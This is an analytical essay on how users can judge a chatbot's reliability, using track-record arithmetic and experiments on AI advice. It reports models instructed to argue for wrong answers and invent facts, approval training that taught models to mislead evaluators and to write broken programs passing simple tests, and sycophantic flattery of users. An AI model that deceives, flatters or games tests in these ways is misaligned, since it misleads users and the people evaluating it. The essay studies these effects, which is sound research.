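A user who can't tell from a chatbot's wording whether a reply is right may still know how its earlier replies turned out. Goldman thought that a track record might be a novice's best evidence about an expert. Most regular users have some impression of a chatbot's record, even if it is only a sense that the answers have been good so far. A long enough record can show roughly how many of the next answers will be wrong, but not which ones.

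### How much a clean record rules out

Suppose the patient with the sore knee has taken four of the chatbot's answers to a pharmacist, who confirmed all four. A chatbot with an error rate of e gets n answers right in a row with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. One that is wrong half the time would get four in a row right in about 6% of cases, so the patient may just have been lucky. By the usual convention, a clean record rules out an error rate at 95% confidence if a chatbot with that rate would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that the record leaves open is then

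e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For four answers, this comes to about 53%.

| Checked answers, all right | Highest error rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

Ruling out an error rate above 1% therefore takes 299 checked answers without a mistake. If one answer is wrong, it takes 473.

The 53% is an upper limit, so the patient shouldn't conclude that the chatbot is wrong about half the time. A best guess at its accuracy also depends on what the patient knew beforehand. Suppose the patient thinks it equally likely that the chatbot is a good one, right 95% of the time, or a mediocre one, right 70% of the time. Each right answer multiplies the odds that it is the good one by 0.95/0.70, or about 1.36. Four right answers raise the probability from 50% to 77%. A wrong answer divides the odds by 0.30/0.05, or 6, so a mistake on the fifth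 question would lower the probability to 36%.

In this example, one wrong answer cancels out about six right ones. If the choice were between a chatbot that is right 99% of the time and one that is right 95% of the time, one wrong answer would cancel out about 39 right ones. Good systems and slightly worse ones both give mostly right answers, so they differ mainly in their mistakes.

These calculations hold only if the next question resembles the earlier ones, the system has not changed, and the user knows which of its answers were right. The last condition often fails. If the patient notices only half of the chatbot's mistakes, 299 apparently faultless answers rule out only error rates above about 2%. In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, 18% of ChatGPT users said they had never come across a made-up answer and another 14% were unsure. Some of them may have asked easy questions and others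 may have missed the mistakes, but both groups would remember seeing none.

Users who know something about a subject can still miss wrong advice. In *Misplaced Trust*, Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020) gave machine recommendations to 175 adults who were comparing the sizes of crowds and identifying similar-looking animals. Participants accepted wrong recommendations even on tasks they usually got right.

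### Five conversations with an adviser

In many experiments on AI advice, participants are told the right answer after each question. This ground-truth feedback lets them quickly build an accurate record of the AI's performance. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024) used it when testing whether confidence scores help people, but cautions that users in practice may never learn whether the model was right.

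*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how much difference the feedback makes. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser by text message, for up to five minutes each, and answered those questions again. In the first three experiments, the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to make things up. Participants knew only that the adviser "may not always be correct".

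The adviser established its track record in the first four conversations, arguing for the right answer in all four, two or none of them, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how many participants ended up with its answer.

The first experiment, with 123 students, gave feedback after every conversation, and the second, with 128, gave none. In both, the last question was one the participant had been unsure about, and the adviser argued for the right answer about half the time. The third experiment, with 420 students, assigned feedback at random and dropped the adviser that was right half the time. Its last question was the one the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, so the adviser always argued for a wrong answer. Some participants saw only a one-line hint stating the adviser's answer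 instead of having a conversation.

The table gives the share of participants who adopted the adviser's answer to the last question.

| Experiment | Feedback | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, conversation | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, conversation | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, conversation | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3, conversation | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
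| 3, hint | Yes | 25% | not tested | 6% |
| 3, hint | No | 19% | not tested | 16% |

When participants received feedback, they followed an adviser with a good record far more than one with a bad record, but the record made no detectable difference when they received none. In the third experiment, the consistently wrong adviser persuaded 48% of people and the consistently right one 38%, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

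Participants with feedback still did not make full use of an adviser's bad record. When a question has only two options, users can find the right answer by choosing the opposite of what an always-wrong adviser recommends. Yet in the first experiment, 61% of participants followed such an adviser after it had made four mistakes in a row. They had been so unsure of their own answers that about 40% would have switched by chance, but 61% is reliably higher.

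In the third experiment, feedback made participants more likely to believe the adviser's first mistake. After learning that the adviser had been right four times, 67% gave up a right answer for its wrong one. Without feedback, an adviser with the same perfect record persuaded only 38%. With about 50 people in each group, this difference is unlikely to be chance, though Jones and colleagues do not test it separately.

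The participants who switched to the adviser's answer made a reasonable choice, even though the researchers had arranged for that answer to be wrong. Feedback had just shown them that two of their own four confident answers were wrong and that the adviser was right about all four. Across the experiments, 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

### Noticing mistakes without blaming the adviser

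Participants without feedback had some sense of when the adviser was wrong. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, when the adviser disagreed with them, they accepted 81% of its right answers and 48% of its wrong ones. But on the last question, they followed the adviser that had been wrong four times about as readily as the one that had been right. They seem to have kept their own answer on some questions without concluding that the adviser was unreliable. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be confident enough to keep an answer but not to dismiss whoever disputes it.

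In the second experiment, participants rated the consistently right adviser as having made fewer false statements than the other two (3.0 against 4.0 on a seven-point scale), but they followed all three equally. Even with feedback, they couldn't tell why an adviser was wrong. They rated honest error and deliberate deception as about equally likely, although the researchers had instructed the model to mislead.

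People resisted wrong answers better when they were surer of their own answer to begin with. Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations in which the adviser's record could not have affected the comparison. The adviser was about one percentage point more persuasive when it was right than when it was wrong among participants who were 50% confident in their own answer, and about 17 points more persuasive among those who were 90% confident. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a related pattern among 27 people whose first answer differed from the AI's. They adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when they were least confident and 35.9% of the time when they were most confident. The patient, who has no firm view about painkillers and blood thinners, would be among the easiest to persuade of either a right or a wrong answer.

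### Hints and human advisers

Conversation was much more persuasive than a bare hint. In the third experiment, 42% of participants adopted the last answer, which was wrong, after a conversation, compared with 17% after a hint. A good track record made both hints and conversations more persuasive, by about the same amount on the main measure. This suggests that participants were learning how often the source was right, and that conversation was also persuasive in itself.

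Without feedback, participants were no more likely to accept a right hint than a wrong one on the first four questions (25% against 32%). A conversation, by contrast, gave participants some chance to spot a bad argument, at least on questions where they felt confident.

In the fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues compared the chatbot with human advisers. They recruited 386 adults online and gave some of them the adviser's role and the same instructions as the model. OpenAI had deprecated GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5. All participants taking advice received feedback, and their adviser had been right either two or four times before the last question. Across all five conversations, participants ended up with the model's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time, including when the adviser agreed with them from the start. When adviser and participant disagreed in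 the first conversation, before there was any track record, the model persuaded 83% of participants, and human advisers persuaded 50%.

On the last question, the model persuaded 90% of participants if it had been right every time and 55% if it had been right half the time. Human advisers persuaded 51% and 45%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People may expect a machine to perform more consistently than a person, which would make its record a better guide. Jones and colleagues also suggest that the human advisers gained little from being right because they explained themselves badly. When arguing for a right answer, human advisers made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 4.8% for the model.

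Participants may have been better at judging the human advisers' answers than the model's. On the last question, they accepted 65% of the humans' right answers and 33% of their wrong ones (a d-prime of about 0.83), compared with 78% and 63% for the model (about 0.44). The study was too small to establish that this difference is real. It also didn't compare the model with experts such as pharmacists, who would be much stronger competition than these human advisers. The advisers were other participants who knew no more than the people they were advising, and about half the time they had to argue against their own answer.

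Other features of the experiments probably make people look more persuadable than they usually are. The researchers chose questions that people find difficult, and students in an earlier trial got only 47% right, slightly worse than guessing. Participants earned nothing for correct answers and were told not to look anything up. They also had only five short conversations, whereas many people use a chatbot for months. Ordinary chatbots are seldom instructed to defend their mistakes, so their errors may come with weaker arguments.

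### Agreement as a substitute for feedback

Without feedback, people can still compare an adviser's answers with their own. If a colleague keeps agreeing with someone about things that person knows well, this is some evidence that the colleague knows them too. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, give the formula for how often two people agree on two-option questions when their mistakes are independent. If the user is right with probability a and the adviser with probability b, then

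agreement rate = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

The first term covers the cases where both are right, and the second covers those where both are wrong. A user who is right 71% of the time will agree with an 80% accurate adviser on about 63% of questions and with a 60% accurate one on about 54%. A 20-point gap in accuracy therefore produces a gap of less than 9 points in agreement. If the user is only guessing, so that a is 50%, the agreement rate is 50% for every adviser. Jones's participants, who got 49% of their initial answers right in the first two experiments, could have learned almost nothing this way.

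Pescetelli and Yeung propose that people improve on simple counting by giving more weight to agreement when they are sure of their own answer. Someone whose confidence is well calibrated and who is 80% sure can infer that an adviser who disagrees has a 20% chance of being right. If they are only 55% sure, that chance is 45%, so they have much less reason to lower their trust in the adviser. People can even learn this way that an adviser is better than they are, because such an adviser agrees with nearly all their confident answers and disagrees mostly where they were unsure. Someone who simply counts disagreements would trust the adviser less after every one.

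In the first experiment, 46 volunteers judged which of two boxes, shown for about a sixth of a second, contained more dots. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that everyone was right about 71% of the time. Four computer-generated advisers, each with a face and a recorded voice, then gave their opinions. Two were right 80% of the time and two 60%. Within each pair, one adviser was always right when it sounded sure, while the other's confidence was unrelated to its accuracy. Over 500 rounds, the more accurate advisers and those whose confidence was informative swayed participants more, with or without feedback.

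That success depended on the advisers' mistakes being independent of the participants' own. In a second experiment, also with 46 people, one adviser was right only 60% of the time but agreed with the participant 80% of the time. It agreed slightly more often when the participant was wrong (83%) than when they were right (79%), so its agreement was, if anything, a sign that the participant was wrong. Participants who got no feedback gave higher trust ratings to advisers who agreed with them, and the advisers' accuracy had no detectable effect on those ratings. Accuracy had some effect on how far the advice moved them, but agreement had more.

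A third experiment, with 48 people in the analysis, kept the advisers' accuracy and overall rate of agreement with participants constant but varied when they agreed. One adviser agreed mostly when participants were sure and right, which is when they least needed support. Without feedback, participants gave this adviser the highest trust ratings, though the difference was statistically reliable for only one of the other two advisers. With feedback, participants gave it the lowest ratings.

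Jaquiery and Yeung (2024), in *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, studied which advisers people choose, which is closer to deciding which chatbot to open. They ran nine experiments, with 360 people in the analysis. Participants tried out two advisers and then picked one for each further question. Some judged dots, as before, and others dated twentieth-century events. The table shows how often they picked the adviser named first.

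| Choice | Dots, no feedback | Dates, no feedback | Dates, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate or less accurate | 57% | 45% | 67% |
| More agreeing or less agreeing | 61% | 63% | 52% |
| Accurate or agreeing | 54% | 49% | 83% |

Feedback led people to choose the more accurate adviser, most clearly when the alternative was an adviser who tended to agree with them. Without feedback, they modestly preferred advisers who agreed with them, and they recognised the more accurate adviser only in the dots task. The shorter record in the dates task may explain this difference. Participants tried each adviser on 60 dot judgements but only 15 dates, and they were right about only 59% of the dates. At the resulting rates of agreement, the more accurate adviser had about an 80% chance of agreeing with a participant more often than the less accurate one did in the dots task, but only about a 50%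 chance in the dates task.

In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants couldn't use this evidence at all. In every group, participants were confident about their answers to the first four questions, and the adviser agreed with them on two and disagreed on the other two. Without feedback, an adviser who was always right therefore had the same record of agreement as one who was always wrong. People didn't learn from the arguments alone, but the results don't rule out that a user could learn something about a chatbot by asking it about a subject the user knows.

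That test works poorly when the user and the chatbot make the same mistakes. Both may have picked up a common misconception from the many web pages that repeat it. A chatbot that adapts its answers to the user's stated opinions will also agree with the user more often without being more accurate. The test is easiest to run on subjects users already understand, where they least need advice.

### After a visible mistake

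Ten years ago, researchers were more worried that people would abandon good systems too quickly. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people who had watched a statistical algorithm make forecasts became less willing to use it, even if they had seen it beat a human forecaster. They lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in the human after the same mistake. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) mentions a possible reason, that users want perfect predictions from algorithms and tolerate few errors.

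Other early results pointed the other way, including those in *Algorithm appreciation: People prefer algorithmic to human judgment* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019). The kind of task seems to matter. The paper reviews studies in which people preferred their friends' recommendations of books, films and jokes to a computer's, and in which people imagining themselves as patients more often followed a recommendation to have an operation if it came from a doctor.

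Newer evidence from chatbots supports part of the 2015 finding. In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, a model that was right only half the time at first persuaded 74% of the participants who disagreed with it, and by the end persuaded 55%. Human advisers with the same record went from 50% to 45%. The model's persuasiveness fell more after its mistakes, as Dietvorst and colleagues would have expected, but it started so much higher that the model was still no less persuasive than the people at the end. Trust in these experiments mostly began high and fell when participants saw evidence of poor performance, while evidence of good performance raised it little.

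Outside the laboratory, Ryser and colleagues asked users how made-up answers had affected their trust in ChatGPT. In their survey, 49% reported no change, 20% a slight loss and 31% a considerable loss. A few lost trust during the survey, when they saw an example of such an answer. One wrote that every answer they had ever received from an AI now felt insecure. These self-reports, collected in the winter of 2024–25, don't show whether anyone later used the chatbot differently.

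Seeing a mistake also seems to matter more than how it is corrected. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026), participants dealt with an adviser who sometimes made errors, and an AI assistant sometimes corrected them. Whether the adviser made errors affected participants' trust and their willingness to use the adviser again more than whether the AI stepped in proactively, reactively or not at all.

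Whether a sharp loss of trust is an overreaction depends on what the user believed before. In the earlier example, where one wrong answer cancels out six right ones, the patient should become much more doubtful after a single mistake. But a user who knows from a large test that a chatbot is wrong 5% of the time learns almost nothing from seeing one error, because they should expect about one in every 20 answers to be wrong. Giving up on the chatbot over that error would be the kind of mistake that Dietvorst and colleagues described.

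### When a record expires

A track record applies only to the mix of questions the user checked. Suppose a user has checked 300 answers without finding a mistake, 285 of them about grammar and cooking and 15 about medicines. For the whole mix, the record rules out an error rate above 1%. For medicines alone, it rules out only rates above 18%. Ruling out an error rate above 1% in each of five subjects would take 1,495 checks in total, with no mistakes found. Questions that are easy for people may be hard for chatbots, so users can't safely assume that a chatbot is reliable on unchecked subjects that seem easy.

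Mistakes can also cluster within a subject. When GPT-5 argued for right answers in the fourth experiment, it made false statements in 23 conversations, and 11 of these were about a single question, whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if it were shrunk to the same size. The model repeatedly said Everest would be about 0.15 millimetres high on the shrunken Earth, when the correct figure is about 0.04. A user could have checked its physics on a dozen other questions without discovering this error.

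Updates create a different problem, because the track record describes a version that the user no longer has. Suppose the patient checks five answers every week. A clean record of 299 answers would take about 60 weeks. If the company replaces the model every six months, the patient can check only about 130 answers from each version. If all of them are correct, that is enough to rule out error rates above about 2.3%. With one check a week, the patient could rule out only error rates above about 11%.

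Researchers can request a particular version of a model by its date. Jones and colleagues did this with GPT-4.5, but still had to switch to GPT-5 for their last experiment. GPT-5 behaved differently under similar instructions. On the same set of questions, GPT-4.5 had given up its assigned position in 4.6% of the conversations in which that position was false, while GPT-5 never did so in 702 conversations. GPT-5 flattered participants in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5. When arguing for a false answer, it made misleading statements in 84% of conversations, compared with 66%. The participants and some of the procedure had also changed, so the change of model may not account for all of these differences.

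The difference matters for anyone who has learned to test a chatbot by arguing with it. Across all four experiments, the models gave up a true position in only one of 1,467 conversations, so a user who saw GPT-4.5 back down had good reason to think its first answer was wrong. After the switch to GPT-5, the same user could have argued just as hard against a false answer without seeing the model back down.

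An update can leave a careful user worse off even if the new version makes fewer mistakes. Suppose the old version fails on five of the 100 kinds of question a user asks, and the user has learned to take those five elsewhere. The new version fails on only three, but the old version handled two of those three well. The user now accepts wrong answers to those two kinds of question, but accepted none before the update.

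Some of the old record may still count if the new version resembles the old one, but users can seldom tell how close the resemblance is. They can keep a set of questions with known answers and ask them again after an update. Twenty such questions would have an 88% chance of exposing at least one mistake if the new version is wrong 10% of the time, but only a 33% chance if it is wrong 2% of the time.

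## How training changes the cues

Users learn from experience which cues go with good answers, but an update can change how a chatbot sounds when it is wrong, as well as how often it is wrong. Developers keep training their systems, partly by rewarding replies that people approve of. People approve of replies that look right to them, so this training may make wrong answers look like right ones.

Suppose a chatbot is right 80% of the time and uses a confident tone in 90% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, a confident answer then has a 90% chance of being right. After a round of training, the confident tone appears in 85% of the wrong answers, and nothing else changes.

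| | Tone in right answers | Tone in wrong answers | Chance right with the tone | Chance right without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 90% | 40% | 90% | 40% |
| After | 90% | 85% | 81% | 73% |

The tone now barely helps the user judge an answer, since any answer from this chatbot has an 80% chance of being right. Out of 1,000 answers, a user who accepts the confident ones now accepts 170 wrong ones, up from 80. Their d-prime falls from 1.53 to 0.25, although they recognise a confident tone as well as before. They may well not notice the change, because the chatbot is just as accurate and sounds better.

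### Training on approval

The usual way to train on approval is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters judge a model's replies or choose between pairs of them. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements, then adjust the first model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. If raters mistake confidence for correctness, the reward model learns to give confident replies higher scores on every practice question.

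When a model can answer a question correctly, it can earn approval through both accuracy and presentation, but otherwise only better presentation can improve its score. Training also has less room to make right answers sound confident. In the example, 90% of them already do, so training can add a confident tone to at most another 10% of right answers, compared with another 60% of wrong ones.

Choosing among drafts has a similar effect, which is easier to calculate. Suppose the chatbot writes several drafts of each reply, either all right or all wrong, and sends one that sounds confident if it can. With n drafts, the share of wrong answers that sound confident rises from 40% to 1 − 0.6ⁿ, which is 64% for two drafts and 87% for four. A confident answer is then right 86% of the time with two drafts and 82% with four. The few replies that still sound hesitant are nearly all wrong, but with four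 drafts they include only 13% of the wrong answers, compared with 60% with a single draft. *Artificial Influence* (2023), an analysis of persuasion by AI, lists the ability to generate many candidate replies and pick the most persuasive as one reason AI systems might persuade better than people.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how approval training affected people's judgement. Evaluators judged answers that two small models gave before and after the training. In a reading task, 35 paid evaluators saw the model's choice between two answers about a long passage, along with its argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests on it.

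The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, once on users' general preferences between chatbot replies and once on people's judgements of similar answers and arguments. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. They used this reward in place of human approval because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted, before | After | All judgements mistaken, before | After |
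|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

After training, the share of answers that evaluators approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the share that were right barely changed. With the trained model, evaluators in one reading condition were wrong 58.5% of the time on two-option questions, which is worse than random guessing. Evaluators don't seem to have become careless, since those in the programming task spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

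Before training, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers were often easy to spot. It sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other, or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. In one case it made up economic statistics, and an evaluator cited them as a reason for agreeing.

Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding correctness itself. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the damage came from rewarding approval rather than from further training in general. The models were small even for 2024, so the effect may be larger or smaller in today's chatbots. The time limits probably also made evaluators easier to mislead, but Wen and colleagues point out that the people whose ratings train real chatbots may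 spend only about a minute on each rating.

Fricker held that listeners may presume speakers are sincere, partly because she thought few people are expert at pretending. Training an AI system to win people's approval can make every mistake it makes sound polished, even if no one intends to deceive the millions of people who use it.

### Cheap and costly signals

According to economists and biologists who study signalling, a sign that others would gain by faking stays reliable if it is much harder to produce falsely than honestly. Confident wording is weak evidence, because "this is safe" takes no more effort to write when it is false. A pharmacist who puts her name to the same advice gives stronger evidence, because she risks her licence if she is careless. The extra difficulty of faking a sign matters more than the total effort it takes. A ten-page letter is a lot of work, but it is little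 evidence of honesty if a liar could write it just as easily.

AI has made it easy to produce some signals of knowledge that used to take effort. A person who can cite a dozen relevant facts in a conversation has probably studied the subject, but a chatbot can produce that many in seconds on almost any subject, and some of them may be false. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI's advantage over human persuaders seems to have come from supplying so many facts. Across four experiments, 6,923 people had 18,978 text conversations with AI systems or human persuaders, without being told which. In the first three experiments, they rated a statement about British policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

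AI moved people's ratings 8.2 points further than ordinary online workers, and 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters who had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them. AI also had a larger effect on what people did. In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity, and those who had talked to AI gave almost 15 pence more, on average, than those who had talked to professional fundraisers.

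The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. It was then no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it. The people it talked to also rated its arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less.

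Hackenburg and colleagues infer that the number of claims accounts for much of AI's advantage. Across 13 groups of persuaders, that number explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. But the limit changed length, speed and the number of claims at once, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The debaters' results also suggest that something else matters. Practising against the AI raised their claims per conversation by about 1.6, or 54%, which implies a total of four or five. They were as persuasive as the slowed-down AI with fewer than half as many claims.

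The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether listeners felt the persuader had "lied or made things up" (a correlation of 0.05). Listeners' sense of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones. The patient with the sore knee may therefore trust a reply about painkillers more because it contains many factual claims, while having almost no sense of how many are false.

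Explanations have also become easy to produce. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), 589 people each rated 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). They then saw an AI system's verdict on each statement and could change their rating. About half the verdicts were wrong. Some participants saw only "this is true" or "this is false", while others also saw an explanation by GPT-3, an early model that the researchers had prompted to argue for the verdict.

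In an earlier version of the paper (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), a wrong verdict alone raised belief in false news headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation increased these errors by another 0.32 and 0.72 points, respectively. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline were no better protected, and when a deceptive explanation supported a false headline, they believed the headline slightly more than others did.

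Danry and colleagues also conclude that deceptive explanations are more persuasive than honest ones, but the evidence for this is weaker. They compared how far each kind of explanation moved people's ratings. If participants already leaned towards the truth, an honest explanation had less room to move them, even if they found it just as convincing. The researchers also hadn't planned this comparison in advance. The experiment does show that, even in the GPT-3 era, a language model could give persuasive reasons for a wrong verdict as well as for a right one, so the mere presence of reasons is poor evidence that a verdict is right.

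Even test results can become a less reliable sign that a program works once training rewards passing tests. A program that passes several tests is usually more likely to work, because it is hard to write a broken program that passes them all. But Wen and colleagues rewarded their programming model for passing simple tests, and afterwards some of its broken programs passed every test the evaluators wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's. The evaluators easily caught the untrained model's mistake but missed the trained model's, because the trained model's program was harder to read and still passed their tests.

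### Agreement and warmth

Raters also like replies that take their side, so training on approval can encourage sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In one case that the news site The Decoder describes, someone asked whether it had been all right to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. OpenAI's GPT-4o called their intention to clean up "commendable" and blamed the park. The most popular human reply on Reddit explained that visitors should take their rubbish home if there are no bins.

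In their preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested models on 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. Reddit users are not an authority on ethics, but if a chatbot sides with half the people others judged to be at fault, its assurance that someone did nothing wrong is weak evidence.

In another experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o. The researchers instructed one version to treat the user's behaviour as justified and the other to treat it as unjustified. People who talked to the agreeable version rated the quality of its replies 9% higher and its competence and reliability 8% higher, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. They became more convinced that they had been in the right and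 less willing to apologise or make amends. Both groups used words such as "objective" and "fair" about equally often to describe the version they talked to.

The experiment shows that people trusted an adviser more when it agreed with them, even though the researchers had fixed its verdict before hearing the story. It doesn't compare flattery with honest advice, because neither version judged the user's conduct on its merits. An adviser who always finds fault is a poor one too, and some of the users may have been in the right. If a developer trained a model on the experiment's ratings, the training would reward agreement. Jones and colleagues likewise found that flattery was the strategy most closely associated with an adviser's success.

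Agreement is especially likely to mislead when users reveal what they hope to hear. If the patient writes "one tablet should be fine, shouldn't it?", a sycophantic chatbot will tend to agree whether or not the tablet is safe. The patient may then treat the reply as a second opinion, although it mostly repeats their own guess.

Training a chatbot to sound warmer can also make it less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) had the chatbot's side of 1,617 conversations rewritten in a warmer style, with instructions to leave the content unchanged. They trained five models to imitate the rewrites and asked the original and warm versions questions with known answers. The warm versions' error rates were 8.6 percentage points higher on medical questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.2 on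 conspiracy theories and similar disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia.

The gap grew from 6.8 points to 11.9 when users expressed sadness while asking the same questions. It also grew when they stated a wrong belief, to about 11 points, or to 12.1 if they expressed an emotion as well. A patient who writes that they are miserable with pain and wrongly think the tablet is safe may therefore get the least reliable advice from a warm chatbot.

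The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above the average of 7.4 for questions without such additions. But other checks support the link with warmth. Ibrahim and colleagues trained two of the models on the same conversations in a cold style, and the cold versions did about as well as the originals or better. Most of the warm models also kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests could miss the problem.

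The experiment shows that making a model friendlier can make it less accurate, which is a problem for anyone who chooses a chatbot because it seems to care. But these models learned by imitating warm replies, without ratings from people, so the experiment doesn't show that training on approval causes the errors. It also doesn't show whether a single chatbot's warmest replies are the ones most likely to be wrong.

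### Whether truth keeps an advantage

Wrong answers might still be detectable, because false claims are harder to fit together with the facts. Some evidence supports this. In Danry's experiment, deceptive explanations did less to make people believe false headlines when the explanation would not have supported the verdict even if it were true. Wen's evaluators also noticed when a model contradicted itself. Jones and colleagues found that advisers did better when arguing for the truth, but only with participants who were already confident in their own answer.

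All of this depends on the listener noticing flaws, and training can remove the most noticeable ones. The contradictions that had helped Wen's evaluators spot wrong answers became rarer after training, but the answers were about as likely to be wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues found that true and false claims were about equally associated with persuasion, so people seem to have been poor at screening out the false ones. True arguments are most likely to keep their advantage over false ones when the user knows enough to check them against something else.

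A chatbot with uninformative cues can still be a better adviser than one with informative cues. Suppose the training in the first example had also raised the chatbot's accuracy from 80% to 95%, and that, as in that example, the trained chatbot sounded confident in 90% of right answers and 85% of wrong ones. A user who accepted every answer would be right 95% of the time, whereas even the confident answers from the old version were right only 90% of the time.

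Persuasive AI can also be accurate. Some of the models in Hackenburg's experiments made more accurate claims, on average, than the human persuaders, although others were far less accurate. People who talk to one of the more accurate models may end up well informed, but the credit belongs to whoever built and instructed it, because people could hardly have distinguished it from the less accurate models by how convincing it was.

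### Whether developers will keep cues honest

Developers can make a chatbot less sycophantic, and they have some reason to. In 2025, OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o after complaints that it flattered users too much. The company acted because the flattery had become obvious, so this kind of correction doesn't catch milder forms. Cheng and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o from before that update and still found cases where it sided with people whom others had judged to be in the wrong.

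It is unclear how sycophantic the chatbots of late 2026 are. Cheng and colleagues ran their tests between March and August 2025, and developers have since replaced many of the models they tested. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, GPT-5 flattered people far less often than GPT-4.5 did, which suggests that models can improve. But those models were following instructions to persuade, and less flattery doesn't necessarily mean less agreement with mistaken users. According to The Decoder, even the least sycophantic model in Cheng's tests took the user's side far more often than people did.

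Developers can also reward correctness instead of approval, as Wen's comparison shows, at least for questions whose answers someone can check. Training for calibrated confidence also rewards the model for admitting doubt, though its benefits have carried over only partly to unfamiliar questions. Advice about a quarrel with a friend can't be checked against a known answer, so for such questions developers may have little to guide them except what people say they like.

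Repeated use could discipline developers, because a company that wants customers to return has a reputation to protect. *Artificial Influence* notes that AI systems lack the concern for reputation that people have, so this pressure has to work through the company. Suppose that making a wrong answer look right earns a company £1 in continued custom, and that each mistake a user discovers costs it £20 in cancelled subscriptions. Looking right then pays if

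chance of discovery × £20 < £1

which means that users discover fewer than one in 20 of the mistakes. A user who travels to a shop that turns out to be closed will discover the mistake the same day. A patient who takes a risky combination of drugs and feels fine may never discover it. On this reasoning, reputation protects users best on questions where they would have found out anyway, and least on those where they depend most on the cues.

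But users' first impressions can also give a company a reason to make its chatbot more agreeable, if it measures only whether users come back. In Cheng's experiment, people were more willing to return to the agreeable chatbot straight after using it, before they could have learned whether its advice had worked.

It is less clear how much influence builds up over many conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 participants again, typically ten months after a single conversation, and found that AI's effect on their attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The study didn't test the effect of consulting the same chatbot every day. Someone who does this may also act on its advice long before the effect of any one conversation has faded.

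## Cross-checks a user can make

Training can make a chatbot's wrong answers look much like its right ones. A user who learns little from looking at an answer can still ask again, ask another system or open a cited source, all without following the reasoning. But a check only helps if it tends to give a different result when the answer is wrong than when it is right.

### Asking again

If a chatbot gives two different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. Asking again therefore catches some guesses, since a model that is guessing tends to vary its answer, but it misses mistakes that the model makes nearly every time. If a chatbot states the same wrong dose in 90% of its replies, a patient who has been told that dose has a 10% chance of getting a different answer by asking once more, and a 41% chance of getting at least one by asking five more times.

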